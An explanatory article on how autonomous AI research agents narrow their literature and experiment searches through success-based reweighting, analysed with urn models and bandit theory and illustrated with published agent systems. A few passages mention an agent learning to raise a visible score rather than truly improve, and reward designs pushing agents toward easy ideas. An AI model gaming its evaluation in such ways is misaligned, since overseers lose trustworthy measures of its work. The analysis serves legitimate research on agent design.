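# Self-reinforcing search narrowing in autonomous research agents

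## How a research agent's successes steer its next search

An AI research agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does part of a researcher's work by repeating a cycle. It chooses something to look for or try, does it, judges the result and chooses again. Some agents read papers and propose hypotheses, others write code and run experiments with it, and a few do both. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to June 2026. It reports that The AI Scientist produced complete papers for about $15 each, and that FARS produced 100 papers in a continuous 228-hour run. The survey also covers agents that explore the literature over several rounds, moving between papers by text similarity or citations.

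An agent that runs for hundreds of cycles has to divide its effort, and many designs let earlier results guide the division. This is usually desirable, but it can reinforce itself. An area that yields useful results early receives more searches, which yield more results, and the agent drops the other areas before finding out what they contain. An area is a group of similar papers or research directions, such as those that cite the same references. An area's share is the fraction of the agent's searches that goes to it, and narrowing is a fall over time in the number of areas with more than a negligible share.

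Narrowing is fine if the search ends up where the good papers are, but it becomes a problem when the end point depends on early luck rather than on which area is best. This is called lock-in. No study appears to have directly tested whether an agent that reweights its literature search by past success falls into lock-in. The evidence comes from related cases, and how well each one applies depends on how closely its feedback loop resembles the one described below.

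### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent is looking for useful papers across ten areas. In one area, 15% of searches turn up something useful, compared with 5% in each of the other nine. The agent doesn't know these rates and can learn them only by searching.

The agent might start by giving every area a weight of one, so that each has a 10% share. It draws an area at random in proportion to these shares, say area 4, writes a query, and reads the results. A judge, often another call to a language model, decides whether any of the papers is useful, and this verdict is the success signal. If it is yes, the agent adds one to area 4's weight. Area 4 now has two of the eleven points, so its share rises to 18% and every other area's share falls to 9%. If the verdict is no, the weights stay the same. Then the agent draws again. Reweighting means changing the odds in this way based on past success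 signals, and adding one point per success is about the simplest rule for doing it.

An agent that divides its searches evenly among areas finds on average 6 useful papers per 100 searches. One that puts all its searches into the best area finds 15, and one that puts them all into an ordinary area finds 5. Narrowing can therefore more than double what an agent finds, but an agent that narrows onto the wrong area does slightly worse than one that never learns from its results.

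Early results are a poor guide to which of these it will be. After 100 searches spread evenly over ten areas, the good area has produced 1.5 successes on average and each ordinary area 0.5. But the good area has the most successes outright in only about 29% of cases. In about 42%, at least one ordinary area has more, and in the rest the good area ties for the most. The good area has better odds than any single ordinary area, but there are nine ordinary areas, so at least one often does as well or better by chance.

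Success rates this low are realistic. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a rate just under 3%. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-day run in which a system rewrote a research agent's code 99 times and kept seven of the rewrites. Two other complete runs kept two and four. In these loops, each success raises the standard the next must meet, whereas the ten-area example holds its success rates fixed. A literature search lies somewhere in between, because finding one good paper in an area doesn't make the area harder, but the area can run out of good papers.

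### Why the record is one-sided

Whatever rule an agent uses, it sees the outcomes only of what it tried. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for agents that edit code. At each step, a language model looks at the current program and a summary of the history, then proposes one change. The loop runs the changed program, measures a score, and keeps the change if the score improves by more than a small threshold meant to filter out noise. Only the change that ran gets a score, and the history passed to the next step contains nothing about the other changes the model could have proposed.

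As a result, the agent corrects its overestimates of an area's success rate, but not the underestimates that make it give up on an area. The chance that the good area's first three searches all fail is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. If the agent gives up on it then, its record stays at zero out of three for the rest of the run. If an ordinary area happens to score one out of three, its estimated success rate is 33%, so the agent keeps searching there, and the new results pull the estimate down towards the true 5%.

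This is why agents need some exploration (searching uncertain areas to learn about them) alongside exploitation (searching where the record is already good). Too little exploration may do less harm in literature search than in code editing, because papers can point to areas the agent hasn't searched, while a failed edit to a training script doesn't. For example, a paper found in area 4 cites papers in area 7, and a review article may describe half a dozen areas the agent never asked about. How much this helps will depend on whether the agent follows up on things it wasn't looking for.

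### Where past success enters existing systems

Past success influences published research agents in several ways, which vary in strength and in how easily an operator can undo them. An explicit table of weights over areas of the literature is rarely one of them.

The simplest method is to keep a change when it improves a score and discard it otherwise. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gives an agent a single file containing a small language model and its training code. The agent edits the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how many bits the model needs per byte of text held back from training. It keeps the edit only if that number falls. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The system doesn't use weights to choose what to try next. Success steers the search because every new edit starts from the code produced by earlier accepted edits,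 so an approach that needed a different starting point has to beat a program already tuned around something else. The system follows one path at a time, but according to Kahn, Karpathy wants later versions to have many agents working in parallel, more like a research community than a single PhD student.

AIDE, the research agent that Srikanth and colleagues set out to improve, keeps a tree of all its attempted solutions and could in principle return to any of them. Its starting version was greedy, meaning that it always built the next attempt on the highest-scoring solution so far. The outer process that rewrote AIDE's code was also greedy, since it always edited the best agent graded so far. The grades came from held-out data that the agent under revision never saw. This guards against an agent that has merely learned to raise the visible score, but it doesn't widen the range of agents the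 process tries. One of the improvements the process found was a new search policy for AIDE.

Evolutionary systems are less strict. They maintain a population of candidate programs, pick one as a parent, have a language model modify it, score the result and put it back in the pool. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, whose loop *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as an imitation of natural selection. Its database keeps earlier high-quality programs for use as material for new ones. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that when the database is full, it ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. This matters for the one-sided record because the search cannot return to a deleted line of work unless the model happens to produce it again.

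Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe two rules for choosing a parent program in *ShinkaEvolve*, a related open-source system from Sakana AI. One ranks the programs from best to worst and chooses the program at rank r with probability proportional to r^−α, where α sets how strongly the rule favors past success. With five programs and α set to 1, the best is chosen 44% of the time and the worst 9%. With α set to 2, the figures are 68% and 3%. At zero, all programs have equal chances, and as α grows without limit, the rule approaches greedy selection, which always chooses the best program.

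The other rule weights each program by the product of two terms. The first rises with the program's score relative to the median of its group, along an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The second is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has. A strong program with a score term of 0.9 and eight offspring gets a weight of 0.9/9, or 0.1. A middling program with a score term of 0.5 and no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which makes it five times as likely to be chosen. Because each new offspring lowers a program's weight, a strong program cannot dominate the search indefinitely unless the others are very weak.

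ShinkaEvolve also splits its population into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange members. It first picks an island, with equal probability for each, so a weak island is as likely to be chosen as a strong one. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), islands are also used in FunSearch, an earlier system that samples its high-scoring programs into the prompt, and in OpenEvolve, which combines them with a MAP-Elites archive, designed to keep good programs of different kinds and not only the best overall.

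Among evolutionary systems, DeepEvolve comes closest to literature search because it does online research before coding, using a planner, a searcher and a proposal writer. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that the system chooses the best algorithm on the current island as its next candidate with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3. It also shows the model five earlier algorithms as inspiration, always including the current best. If the research stage takes its questions from the chosen algorithm, as the design suggests, then most of what DeepEvolve reads is related to its own best results.

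Unlike programs, most hypotheses in biology cannot be run and scored, at least not within an hour, so systems that produce them tend to have a language model compare them in pairs. The leading example is Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe a tournament that each new hypothesis enters with an Elo rating of 1,200. Under Elo, the chess rating system, the winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The matches are simulated debates, and new and highly rated hypotheses get priority for them. One component of the system keeps refining the highly rated hypotheses, combining them and deriving new ones from them.

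Past successes also influence Co-Scientist's search in two other ways. A supervising component tracks how well each method of producing hypotheses has worked, such as generating new ones or improving old ones, and assigns more work to the more effective methods. Another component summarises patterns in reviews and debates and adds the summary to every component's instructions. The designers also included safeguards against narrowing. Refined hypotheses never replace the originals, a similarity graph helps to remove duplicates, and some of the prompts ask for ideas that differ from the existing ones. Even so, Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that ideas from a Co-Scientist framework were less spread out than human papers in the same areas.

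Ratings can also directly set the odds that an agent is selected. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), coding agents compete in matches, and the agent whose program has the lower error wins. If two agents both start at 1,500, one match moves the winner to 1,516 and the loser to 1,484. Higher-rated agents are more likely to be drawn in later rounds, though one result changes the odds only slightly. Unlike in Co-Scientist, a measured error decides each match. When a model's opinion decides instead, the success signal is only as good as that opinion. This practice continues in *CytoCoScientist* (November 2026), where a language model judges every pair of eligible hypotheses. The stated reason is that an untested hypothesis has no direct empirical score.

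A research agent can carry its successes from one project to the next in a written memory. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on commercial language models, that ranks up to 21 ideas for a research goal in a tournament. A language model then summarises the promising directions in the top three and stores the summary. When the system gets a new goal, it finds the two stored notes whose text is most similar to the goal and adds them to the prompt. The memory also includes failures. If the system cannot get any code to run within its budget, it records the direction as unsuccessful, even though the failure may reflect its coding ability more than the direction's merit.

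Lyu and colleagues tested what the memory contributes on 30 research questions, with a language model as judge. A version without the notes on promising directions lost to the full system on novelty in 67% of comparisons and won 17%. This counts against the simple view that remembering successes makes ideas stale. But the test compared ideas in pairs, so it would not detect whether the full system's 30 ideas were becoming more alike as a group, which could happen even if each was more novel than its counterpart. In their formulas, the system retrieves literature to suit the user's goal and uses the memory alongside it, so past success shapes the ideas more directly than it shapes the reading. ShinkaEvolve does something similar within a single run, periodically summarising what its successful programs have in common and adding recommendations to the prompt.

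The last route changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) applies it to research ideas, using the open model Qwen3-30B. The model proposes ideas, an automated system implements and runs them, and the result is the reward. For ideas about pre-training a language model, the reward is one divided by the final loss, a measure of prediction error, and a run that crashes earns zero. An idea that ends at a loss of 3.2 earns 0.313, and a clearly better one that ends at 3.0 earns 0.333. Going from ordinary to good therefore adds 0.02 to the reward, while going from crashing to running adds fifteen times as much. This favours ideas that are likely to run over ambitious ones that are hard to implement. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports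 results consistent with this. After similar training, the models converged on simple ideas, and the average result improved but the best did not.

An operator can quickly delete a memory file or reset a table of ratings, but preferences trained into a model's parameters persist across every later project, and no log records where they came from.

### Three causes of a narrow search

An agent's searches can cluster in two or three areas without self-reinforcing narrowing. At least three mechanisms produce the same pattern, and they require different remedies.

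In this feedback loop, the agent spreads its searches broadly at first, then narrows them as successes accumulate. Another run from the same starting point may narrow to a different area.

Another is the bias a language model acquires in training. Even with no record of success to go on, it will write search queries about some topics more often than others. Suppose that in the ten-area example the model directs only one query in 200 to the good area, simply because few texts in its training data discussed it. The search is then narrow from the first day, before any reweighting. The comparison by Tang and Yang includes a check on this. Besides testing four agent frameworks, they had models write one idea in a single pass from a handful of papers, without any further retrieval, revision or feedback. Those ideas were also more concentrated than the human papers, and a feedback loop can't have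 caused that.

The two causes can also compound. He and colleagues followed code-editing agents over 500 rounds and found that the agents kept changing different lines of code, but the variety in the kinds of change they attempted fell by half or more. They describe the model as starting with a strong preference for adjusting the optimizer and the learning rate, which the pressure to get edits accepted then amplifies.

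The remaining cause is a judge that favours familiar work. Suppose the judge recognises every useful paper in the nine ordinary areas but only one in three in the good area, because the work there is unfamiliar. The agent then records a success rate of 5% in the good area instead of 15%, which makes it look like all the others. No amount of exploration will reveal the difference, whereas more exploration can correct a feedback loop.

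Some evidence suggests that model judges have trouble assessing novelty. Gottweis and colleagues asked the reviewing component of Co-Scientist to rate the novelty of already published ideas out of ten. Its average rating was 2.38 with access to a search engine and 6.14 without it. Kong and colleagues likewise conclude that even the strongest models do not judge novelty reliably. The Co-Scientist figures show that a judge without search mistakes old ideas for new ones, but not that it prefers old ideas, which would take a comparison with ideas that really are new. An automatic test can also favour familiar ideas without assessing novelty, because the zero reward for a crashed run penalises whatever is hard to build.

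In principle, the causes of narrowing can be told apart. A model's habits appear in the first few searches and remain after the agent's record is deleted. A judge's preferences remain when the agent has to search every area equally, but change when a different judge scores the same papers. If runs that start alike diverge, the feedback loop is a likely cause, although a loop that works well will lead most runs to the same good area and so won't produce this divergence. Few experiments vary these causes one at a time.

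### Measuring how broad a search is

Any count of areas depends on how one draws their boundaries. Tang and Yang group papers by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as related when their reference lists overlap. A common alternative is to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The distance between two texts can then be measured by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a distance of 1. The average cosine distance over all pairs in a collection measures its spread without requiring any boundaries. Three ideas with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 have an average distance of 0.4.

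Jaccard overlap is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If an agent retrieved ten papers last week and ten this week, and four appear in both lists, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. A rising overlap from week to week means the agent keeps coming back to the same papers.

Once the areas are fixed, Shannon entropy summarizes their shares in one number. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Ten equal shares give 2.30, and a single area with everything gives 0. Most people find entropy values hard to interpret, so it helps to take the exponential, which gives the effective number of areas. This is ten in the first case and one in the second.

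Measured concentration depends on whether one counts all searches or only successes. He and colleagues count successes, computing entropy over nine categories of edit from the 20 most recently accepted edits. In the ten-area example, a search spread equally across all areas draws a quarter of its successes from the good area, so the effective number calculated from successes would be 9.1 instead of 10. Part of the apparent concentration would reflect only that one area is better. Using shares of all searches, including failed ones, avoids this problem.

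The table shows these measures for the ten-area example at four stages of concentration. In each row, one area has the share in the first column and the other nine split the rest equally. The last two columns give the average number of useful papers per 100 searches, depending on whether the favoured area is the good one.

| Share of the favoured area | Entropy | Effective number of areas | Useful papers if it is the good area | Useful papers if it is an ordinary area |
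|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.79 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| 91% | 0.50 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

In each row, entropy and the effective number are the same whichever area the agent has settled on, but at 91% the yield differs by a factor of nearly three. A log of searches can therefore show that an agent has narrowed, but someone has to search the areas it left to find out whether it narrowed onto the right one.

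## Urn models: what follows from counting successes

In the ten-area example, each successful search adds one point to that area's weight. This rule is a version of the Pólya urn, which probability theorists have studied since the 1920s. Each area is a colour, and each point of its weight is a ball of that colour in an urn. The agent draws a ball at random, searches that colour's area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the search succeeds.

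*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses this urn to model software that sends police where past records show the most crime. In the basic version, each day a draw from the urn decides which of two regions a single officer patrols. If the officer discovers an incident, the urn gains a ball of that region's colour. The unpatrolled region adds nothing to the record that day, however much crime it has.

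For a research agent, a region corresponds to a research area, a day's patrol to one search, a discovered incident to a useful paper, and the incident log to the table of weights. The model also covers crimes that residents report, which correspond to anything that reaches the agent regardless of where it is searching, such as journal alerts or a colleague's suggestions.

Policing and literature search have different goals, however. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, so that a region with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols. An agent meant to find as many useful papers as possible should put nearly all its searches into the best area, provided the success rates stay fixed. Concentrating on one area can therefore be the right outcome in literature search, even though it is a failure in policing. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs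 generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, recommend much the same urn for clinical trials because it sends a growing majority of patients to the better treatment.

The urn model assumes fixed success rates, but real research areas can run out of good papers, so the model probably overstates how long a search would stay in one area.

### Equal areas: the final shares are a matter of luck

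Suppose two areas, red and black, have the same success rate and start with one ball each. Failures leave the urn unchanged, so only the order of the successes matters. The first success is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, two of the three balls are now red, and the next success is red with probability 2/3. The chance that both are red is then 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 successes, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely.

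In the long run, red's share settles at a value drawn at random from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, the distribution is uniform, so a final share of 3% is as likely as one of 50%. In one run out of five, one area ends up with more than 90% of the searches, even though the two areas are identical. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that researchers in several fields have rediscovered this random limit and that economists call it lock-in.

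The share settles because each new ball matters less than the one before. A third ball can move red's share from 50% to 67%, but the 201st moves it by at most half a percentage point. The Beta result also shows how soon the outcome is largely fixed, because it applies equally well with the urn's current contents as the starting point. If the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 black, red's final share will average 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If 10% of searches succeed, the urn reaches 100 balls after about 980 searches.

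Starting with more balls makes the final share depend less on luck. Its standard deviation is 29 percentage points with one ball of each colour, 11 with ten and 3.5 with a hundred. But the agent also responds more slowly to real differences between areas.

An agent choosing among ten equal areas keeps searching all of them. Their final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two colours. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) note this in their review of earlier results in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. If each area starts with one ball, the largest ends up with 29% of the searches on average and the smallest with 1%. The average entropy is the same as for searches spread evenly over 6.9 areas. The uneven split doesn't reduce the number of useful papers the agent finds, since every area yields the same. But someone could mistake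 the shares for evidence that some areas are better.

The urn records successes but not the number of searches, so its contents cannot show that the areas have equal success rates. Nine successes in 90 searches is the same rate as one success in 10, but the first adds nine balls to the urn and the second adds one. An agent that also logs its searches can estimate each area's rate by dividing successes by searches. May and Flournoy show that this estimate works in the long run, because the urn never stops drawing either colour, even when one colour's share is falling towards zero.

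### Unequal areas: the better one wins, slowly

Now let red succeed in 10% of searches and black in 11%. Red's share of the balls then tends to fall from any starting point between 0% and 100%. With half the balls, red gets the next success with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%. With 90% of the balls, the probability is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.011), or 89.1%. The drift stops only at 0% and 100%, and Ensign and colleagues conclude that black's share approaches 100%. *A Central Limit Theorem, and related results* (Aletti, May and Secchi, 2008) proves that the share of the colour with the higher average reward approaches 100% even when some draws add no ball.

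"Ends up" can mean a very long time. To see how long, imagine that every ball in the urn triggers searches independently, at random moments that average one per unit of time. The order of the searches is the same as in the urn, but each colour now grows without reference to the other. Red balls multiply at a rate of 0.10 and black balls at 0.11, like savings accounts paying 10% and 11% interest. After time t, there are roughly e^(0.10t) red balls and e^(0.11t) black ones, each multiplied by a random factor that reflects early luck. Eliminating t gives

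red balls ≈ C × (black balls)^(0.10/0.11),

where C is random but stays fixed within a run.

If C is 1, red has about 285,000 balls when black reaches a million, or 22% of the urn. Reaching that point takes about 12 million searches. C varies a good deal between runs. When each colour starts with one ball, red is ahead after a thousand successes in about a third of runs, and after a million in about a fifth. Over any run that a research agent is likely to make, two areas this similar behave almost as if they were equal. Searching the worse area loses little, at most one useful paper per 100 searches.

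A bigger difference in success rates has a visible effect much sooner. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the analysis to many colours, so it covers the ten-area example, where the success rates are 15% and 5%. The exponent is now 0.05/0.15, or one third. When the good area has 1,000 balls, each ordinary area has about 10. If every area grows at its average rate from one ball, the good area reaches half the balls after about 530 searches and 90% after about 6,300. For comparison, Karpathy's two-day coding run included 700 experiments.

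Bad luck can delay this considerably. In one run out of eight, none of the first ten successes comes from the good area. By then the agent has made about 175 searches, and the good area's share has fallen from 10% to 5%. With average growth from that point, it needs about 1,800 more searches to reach half. It still recovers, because its share never falls to zero. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) distinguishes this kind of dominance, in which the losing areas still get occasional searches forever, from permanent fixation, in which they get none. Lock-in onto a clearly worse area is therefore temporary under this rule, though it may outlast the agent's budget.

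### When success counts for more, or less, than its share

An agent may favour its past successes more strongly than in the basic urn model. Suppose the chance that it searches an area is proportional to the area's number of balls raised to a power g. The basic model has g = 1. With g = 2, the agent is nine times as likely to search an area with three balls as an area with one.

When g is above 1, a single area eventually takes every search. Pemantle gives a proof due to Herman Rubin, which again uses independent clocks. Each area has a clock that rings at each success. When an area with success rate λ has k balls, the average wait for its next ring is 1/(λ × k^g). With g = 2, the average waits for an area starting from one ball add up to (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/λ, or about 1.64/λ. Because this total is finite, the clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. One area's clock does this first,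 when each of the others has rung only a finite number of times. The urn depends only on the order of successes, so from some point on, they all belong to that area. With g = 1, the waits add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...)/λ, which grows without limit, so no clock rings infinitely often in a finite time.

Any area can win this race, including a poor one. In the ten-area example with g = 2, the good area wins in about 65% of runs. In the other 35%, the agent ends up permanently searching a single ordinary area.

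The outcome also becomes predictable once the counts are large. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that, with g = 2, the likely winner is then the area with the highest product of success rate and share of the balls. An ordinary area with more than three times as many balls as the good one is therefore likely to win, even though the good area's success rate is three times as high. Oliveira, in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, likewise finds that if one of two equal options has a majority once the counts are large, it will very probably keep it.

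Exponential weighting favors the leader even more strongly. Language models and many learning algorithms turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the score is a running count of successes, each additional success multiplies the area's odds by about 2.7. In an example from Gottfried and Grosskinsky, three equally good options have counts of 6, 4 and 4, and the chance that the leader gets every later success is between 65% and 71%. When the starting counts are large, a constant difference in quality no longer affects which option wins. A softmax over average success rates avoids this problem because an average cannot grow indefinitely.

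When g is below 1, the feedback is too weak for lock-in, and each area's share of searches settles at a fixed value whatever its early luck. By Gottfried and Grosskinsky's formula, this long-run share is proportional to the area's success rate raised to the power g/(1 − g), so areas with equal success rates end up with equal shares. When g = 0.5, the power is 1 and searches divide in proportion to success rates, which is how Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be divided.

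The table gives the long-run results for the ten-area example, with one starting ball in each area.

| Exponent g | Good area's long-run share of searches | Useful papers per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the record) | 10% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 100% in about 65% of runs, 0% in the rest | 15.0 or 5.0, averaging 11.5 |

By this measure g = 1 is best, but it is the boundary above which luck permanently decides the outcome. An exponent somewhat below 1 yields fewer useful papers, but the outcome doesn't depend on the early results.

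Even then, the effect of early luck fades slowly. With g = 0.75 and equal areas, halving the gap between their shares takes 16 times as many successes. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* shows that when g is above one half, one of two equal areas eventually takes a lead in total successes that it never loses, even though the shares converge. The log of a run of ordinary length could therefore look much like lock-in even when the feedback rule makes lock-in impossible.

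### Signals that arrive wherever the agent looks

In the models so far, an area gains balls only when the agent searches it. Ensign and colleagues also let residents' reports add balls. In the research version, each useful paper found by searching adds 1 − w of a ball to its area, and each useful paper that arrives through an alert adds w of a ball. Alerts come from every area at its true success rate, whether or not the agent is searching there.

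Take the two areas with rates of 10% and 11% again, and let x be the weaker one's share of the balls. In each round, the weaker area gains on average 0.10 × [(1 − w)x + w] balls, and the stronger gains 0.11 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]. The shares stop moving when the weaker area's portion of the total gain equals x. If half the weight is on alerts, so that w = 0.5, this condition becomes

0.005x² − 0.11x + 0.05 = 0,

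and the solution between 0 and 1 is 46%. The weaker area would get 47.6% if alerts were the only signal, so the feedback makes little difference. With w = 0.1 it keeps 38%, and with w = 0.01 it keeps 9%. A small outside signal is therefore enough to stop an area from disappearing, though not to undo the effect of the feedback.

The same signal holds back an agent that has found a much better area. In the ten-area example with w = 0.1, the good area's share of searches settles at 61% instead of 100%, and the yield is about 11 useful papers per 100 searches. The calculation also assumes that the alerts are independent of the agent's past choices. Alerts based on papers the agent has already saved, or suggestions from a colleague who mainly reads its reports, would be part of the feedback loop.

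Citations between areas can also add weight to an area the agent isn't searching. Pemantle describes a related urn, named after Bernard Friedman, in which each draw adds many balls of the drawn colour and a few of the other. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. If the two colours are treated symmetrically, each ends up at 50%, however few balls of the other colour are added.

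Here too, the limit is a poor guide to a real run. By the growth rates in the same survey, a million draws reduce the leading colour's advantage in that example by less than 3%. If one ball in ten goes to the other colour, the advantage halves each time the total number of draws grows 32-fold. Citations would have to redirect a substantial part of an agent's attention to undo the effect of early luck within a few thousand searches.

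### Discounting finds from often-searched areas

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes what is recorded but keeps the sampling rule. When a search succeeds, the agent draws a second ball. It adds a new ball to record the success only if the two draws differ in colour.

Suppose red holds 90% of the balls, with success rates still at 10% for red and 11% for black. The urn gains a red ball when a search succeeds on red and the second draw is black, which has probability 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090. The corresponding probability for black is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099. These probabilities are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the success rates. This holds for any mix of balls, because both probabilities contain the product of the two shares, which cancels. Red therefore gains no advantage from being searched nine times as often, and the urn settles at 47.6% red.

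Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with estimated drug-use rates for parts of Oakland, California. They started the urn with 609 and 379 balls, the historical incident counts for the two regions with the most incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of removal each day to imitate limited memory. Under the estimated rates, the first region should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn sent all patrols there without the correction, but settled near 56.7% with it. The researchers then simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial policing system, 300 times. Its allocations varied widely from run to run, but fluctuated around the correct value when the researchers filtered its input in the same way.

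Limited memory makes early luck harder to escape in an urn with no outside signals, because an area whose last ball disappears can never be drawn again. Many research agents also have limited memory, since they lose or summarise old results.

With red at 90%, the correction leaves about 81% of the agent's successes out of the weights, although the agent can still keep the papers themselves. A related approach keeps every success but weights it in inverse proportion to the area's propensity, which is the probability that the agent would search that area.

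The second draw also works exactly only for two areas. With more, an area's chance of gaining a ball is its share times its success rate times one minus its share, and the last factor no longer cancels. At the balance point in the ten-area example, the good area gets 68% of searches, but a share proportional to its success rate would be 25%. Ensign and colleagues expect their approach to extend to more regions, but warn that the much smaller probabilities could cause technical difficulties.

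Proportional shares are not the goal for an agent looking for useful papers. A 25% share for the good area yields 7.5 useful papers per 100 searches, half of what the uncorrected urn eventually achieves. The correction is more useful for estimating how good each area is. A separate rule, such as a bandit algorithm, can then decide where to search. An agent that logs every search can get the same estimates by dividing each area's successes by its searches, so the correction matters most when the record holds only successes, as a written memory of promising directions might.

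Both methods assume that the recorded successes reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and say their solution might fail without it. The correction can't make up for a judge that overlooks useful papers in unfamiliar areas, because it only removes the effect of where the agent searched.

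## Bandit theory: what exploration guarantees promise

An agent that logs failures as well as successes can compare areas by success rate rather than number of successes. Deciding how best to use such a log is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoff rates and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. For a research agent, the options are areas and a payoff is a useful paper. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials, and the name to the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

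The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected payoff an agent loses by not choosing the best option from the start. If μ* is the best area's success rate, the regret after T searches is

R(T) = T × μ* − expected number of useful papers found.

In the ten-area example, where the good area's success rate is 15% and the others' is 5%, a search outside the good area finds on average 0.10 fewer useful papers than a search inside it. Over 10,000 searches, an agent that spreads its effort evenly has a regret of 900, and one that searches only an ordinary area has a regret of 1,000. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of searches. Bandit theorists look for rules whose regret grows more slowly than that, so that the average loss per search shrinks towards zero. Only an agent that narrows can achieve this, because an agent that keeps making a fixed share of its searches in worse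 areas has a fixed average loss per search.

### How the greedy rule loses the best area

Suppose a greedy agent searches each of the ten areas once, then always searches the area with the highest success rate so far. There is an 85% chance that the good area's first search fails and a 37% chance that at least one ordinary area's first search succeeds. Both happen in 31.4% of runs. In those runs, the agent never searches the good area again, because the good area's success rate stays at zero while later failures can lower the ordinary area's rate but never to zero.

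In another 53.6% of runs, all ten first searches fail. If the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps trying areas until one succeeds, then stays there permanently. That area is the good one only a quarter of the time, because the good area's success rate is 15% and the nine ordinary areas' rates add up to 45%. The agent therefore settles on an ordinary area in a further 40.2% of runs, for a total of 71.6%. In the long run, the greedy agent averages between 7.3 and 7.8 useful papers per 100 searches, barely more than the 6 it would find if it ignored its results and about half of what the basic urn eventually achieves.

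More searches at the start make this less likely. With ten in each area, the chance that all of the good area's searches fail is 20%. But the good area can be permanently excluded even if some of its searches succeed. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses customers who pick products by their reviews, which is mathematically the same as one greedy agent. In its proof for two options, the better option's early average falls below some level, and the worse option's average never does. These events depend on different draws, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, which is greater than zero.

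The resulting chance of failure falls slowly as the starting data grows. Banihashem and colleagues proved a bound that shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of initial searches per area, as long as the gap between the areas' success rates is small by comparison. Going from 100 initial searches to 2,500 reduces the bound by a factor of five. Considering only the chance that every initial search of the better area fails would understate the risk. With success rates of 10% and 11% and 100 initial searches in each area, that chance is about 1 in 115,000. The proof leaves a constant unspecified, and the constant gets worse for success rates close to zero, so the bound doesn't give an exact probability for a research agent.

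### Optimism, prior beliefs and short sessions

An agent can allow for uncertainty by giving each area a range instead of a single estimate. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, the range is the area's average plus or minus √(η/n), where n is the number of searches there and η sets how much uncertainty the agent allows for. With η = 1 and 100 searches, the range extends 10 percentage points in each direction. The agent picks any value from each area's range and searches the area with the highest value. The model covers optimists, who use the top of the range, pessimists, who use the bottom, and agents that pick a value at random.

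If η stays fixed as the run gets longer, all of these agents can permanently abandon the better area. The probability is at least e^(−cη), where c is a constant, apart from a factor that depends on the starting data. If this bound were 10% at η = 1, it would be 1% at η = 2 and would never reach zero. Pessimists fail about as often as greedy agents. Optimists fail about as rarely as the bound permits, but η has to increase with the logarithm of the number of searches to keep their regret from growing in proportion to the run's length.

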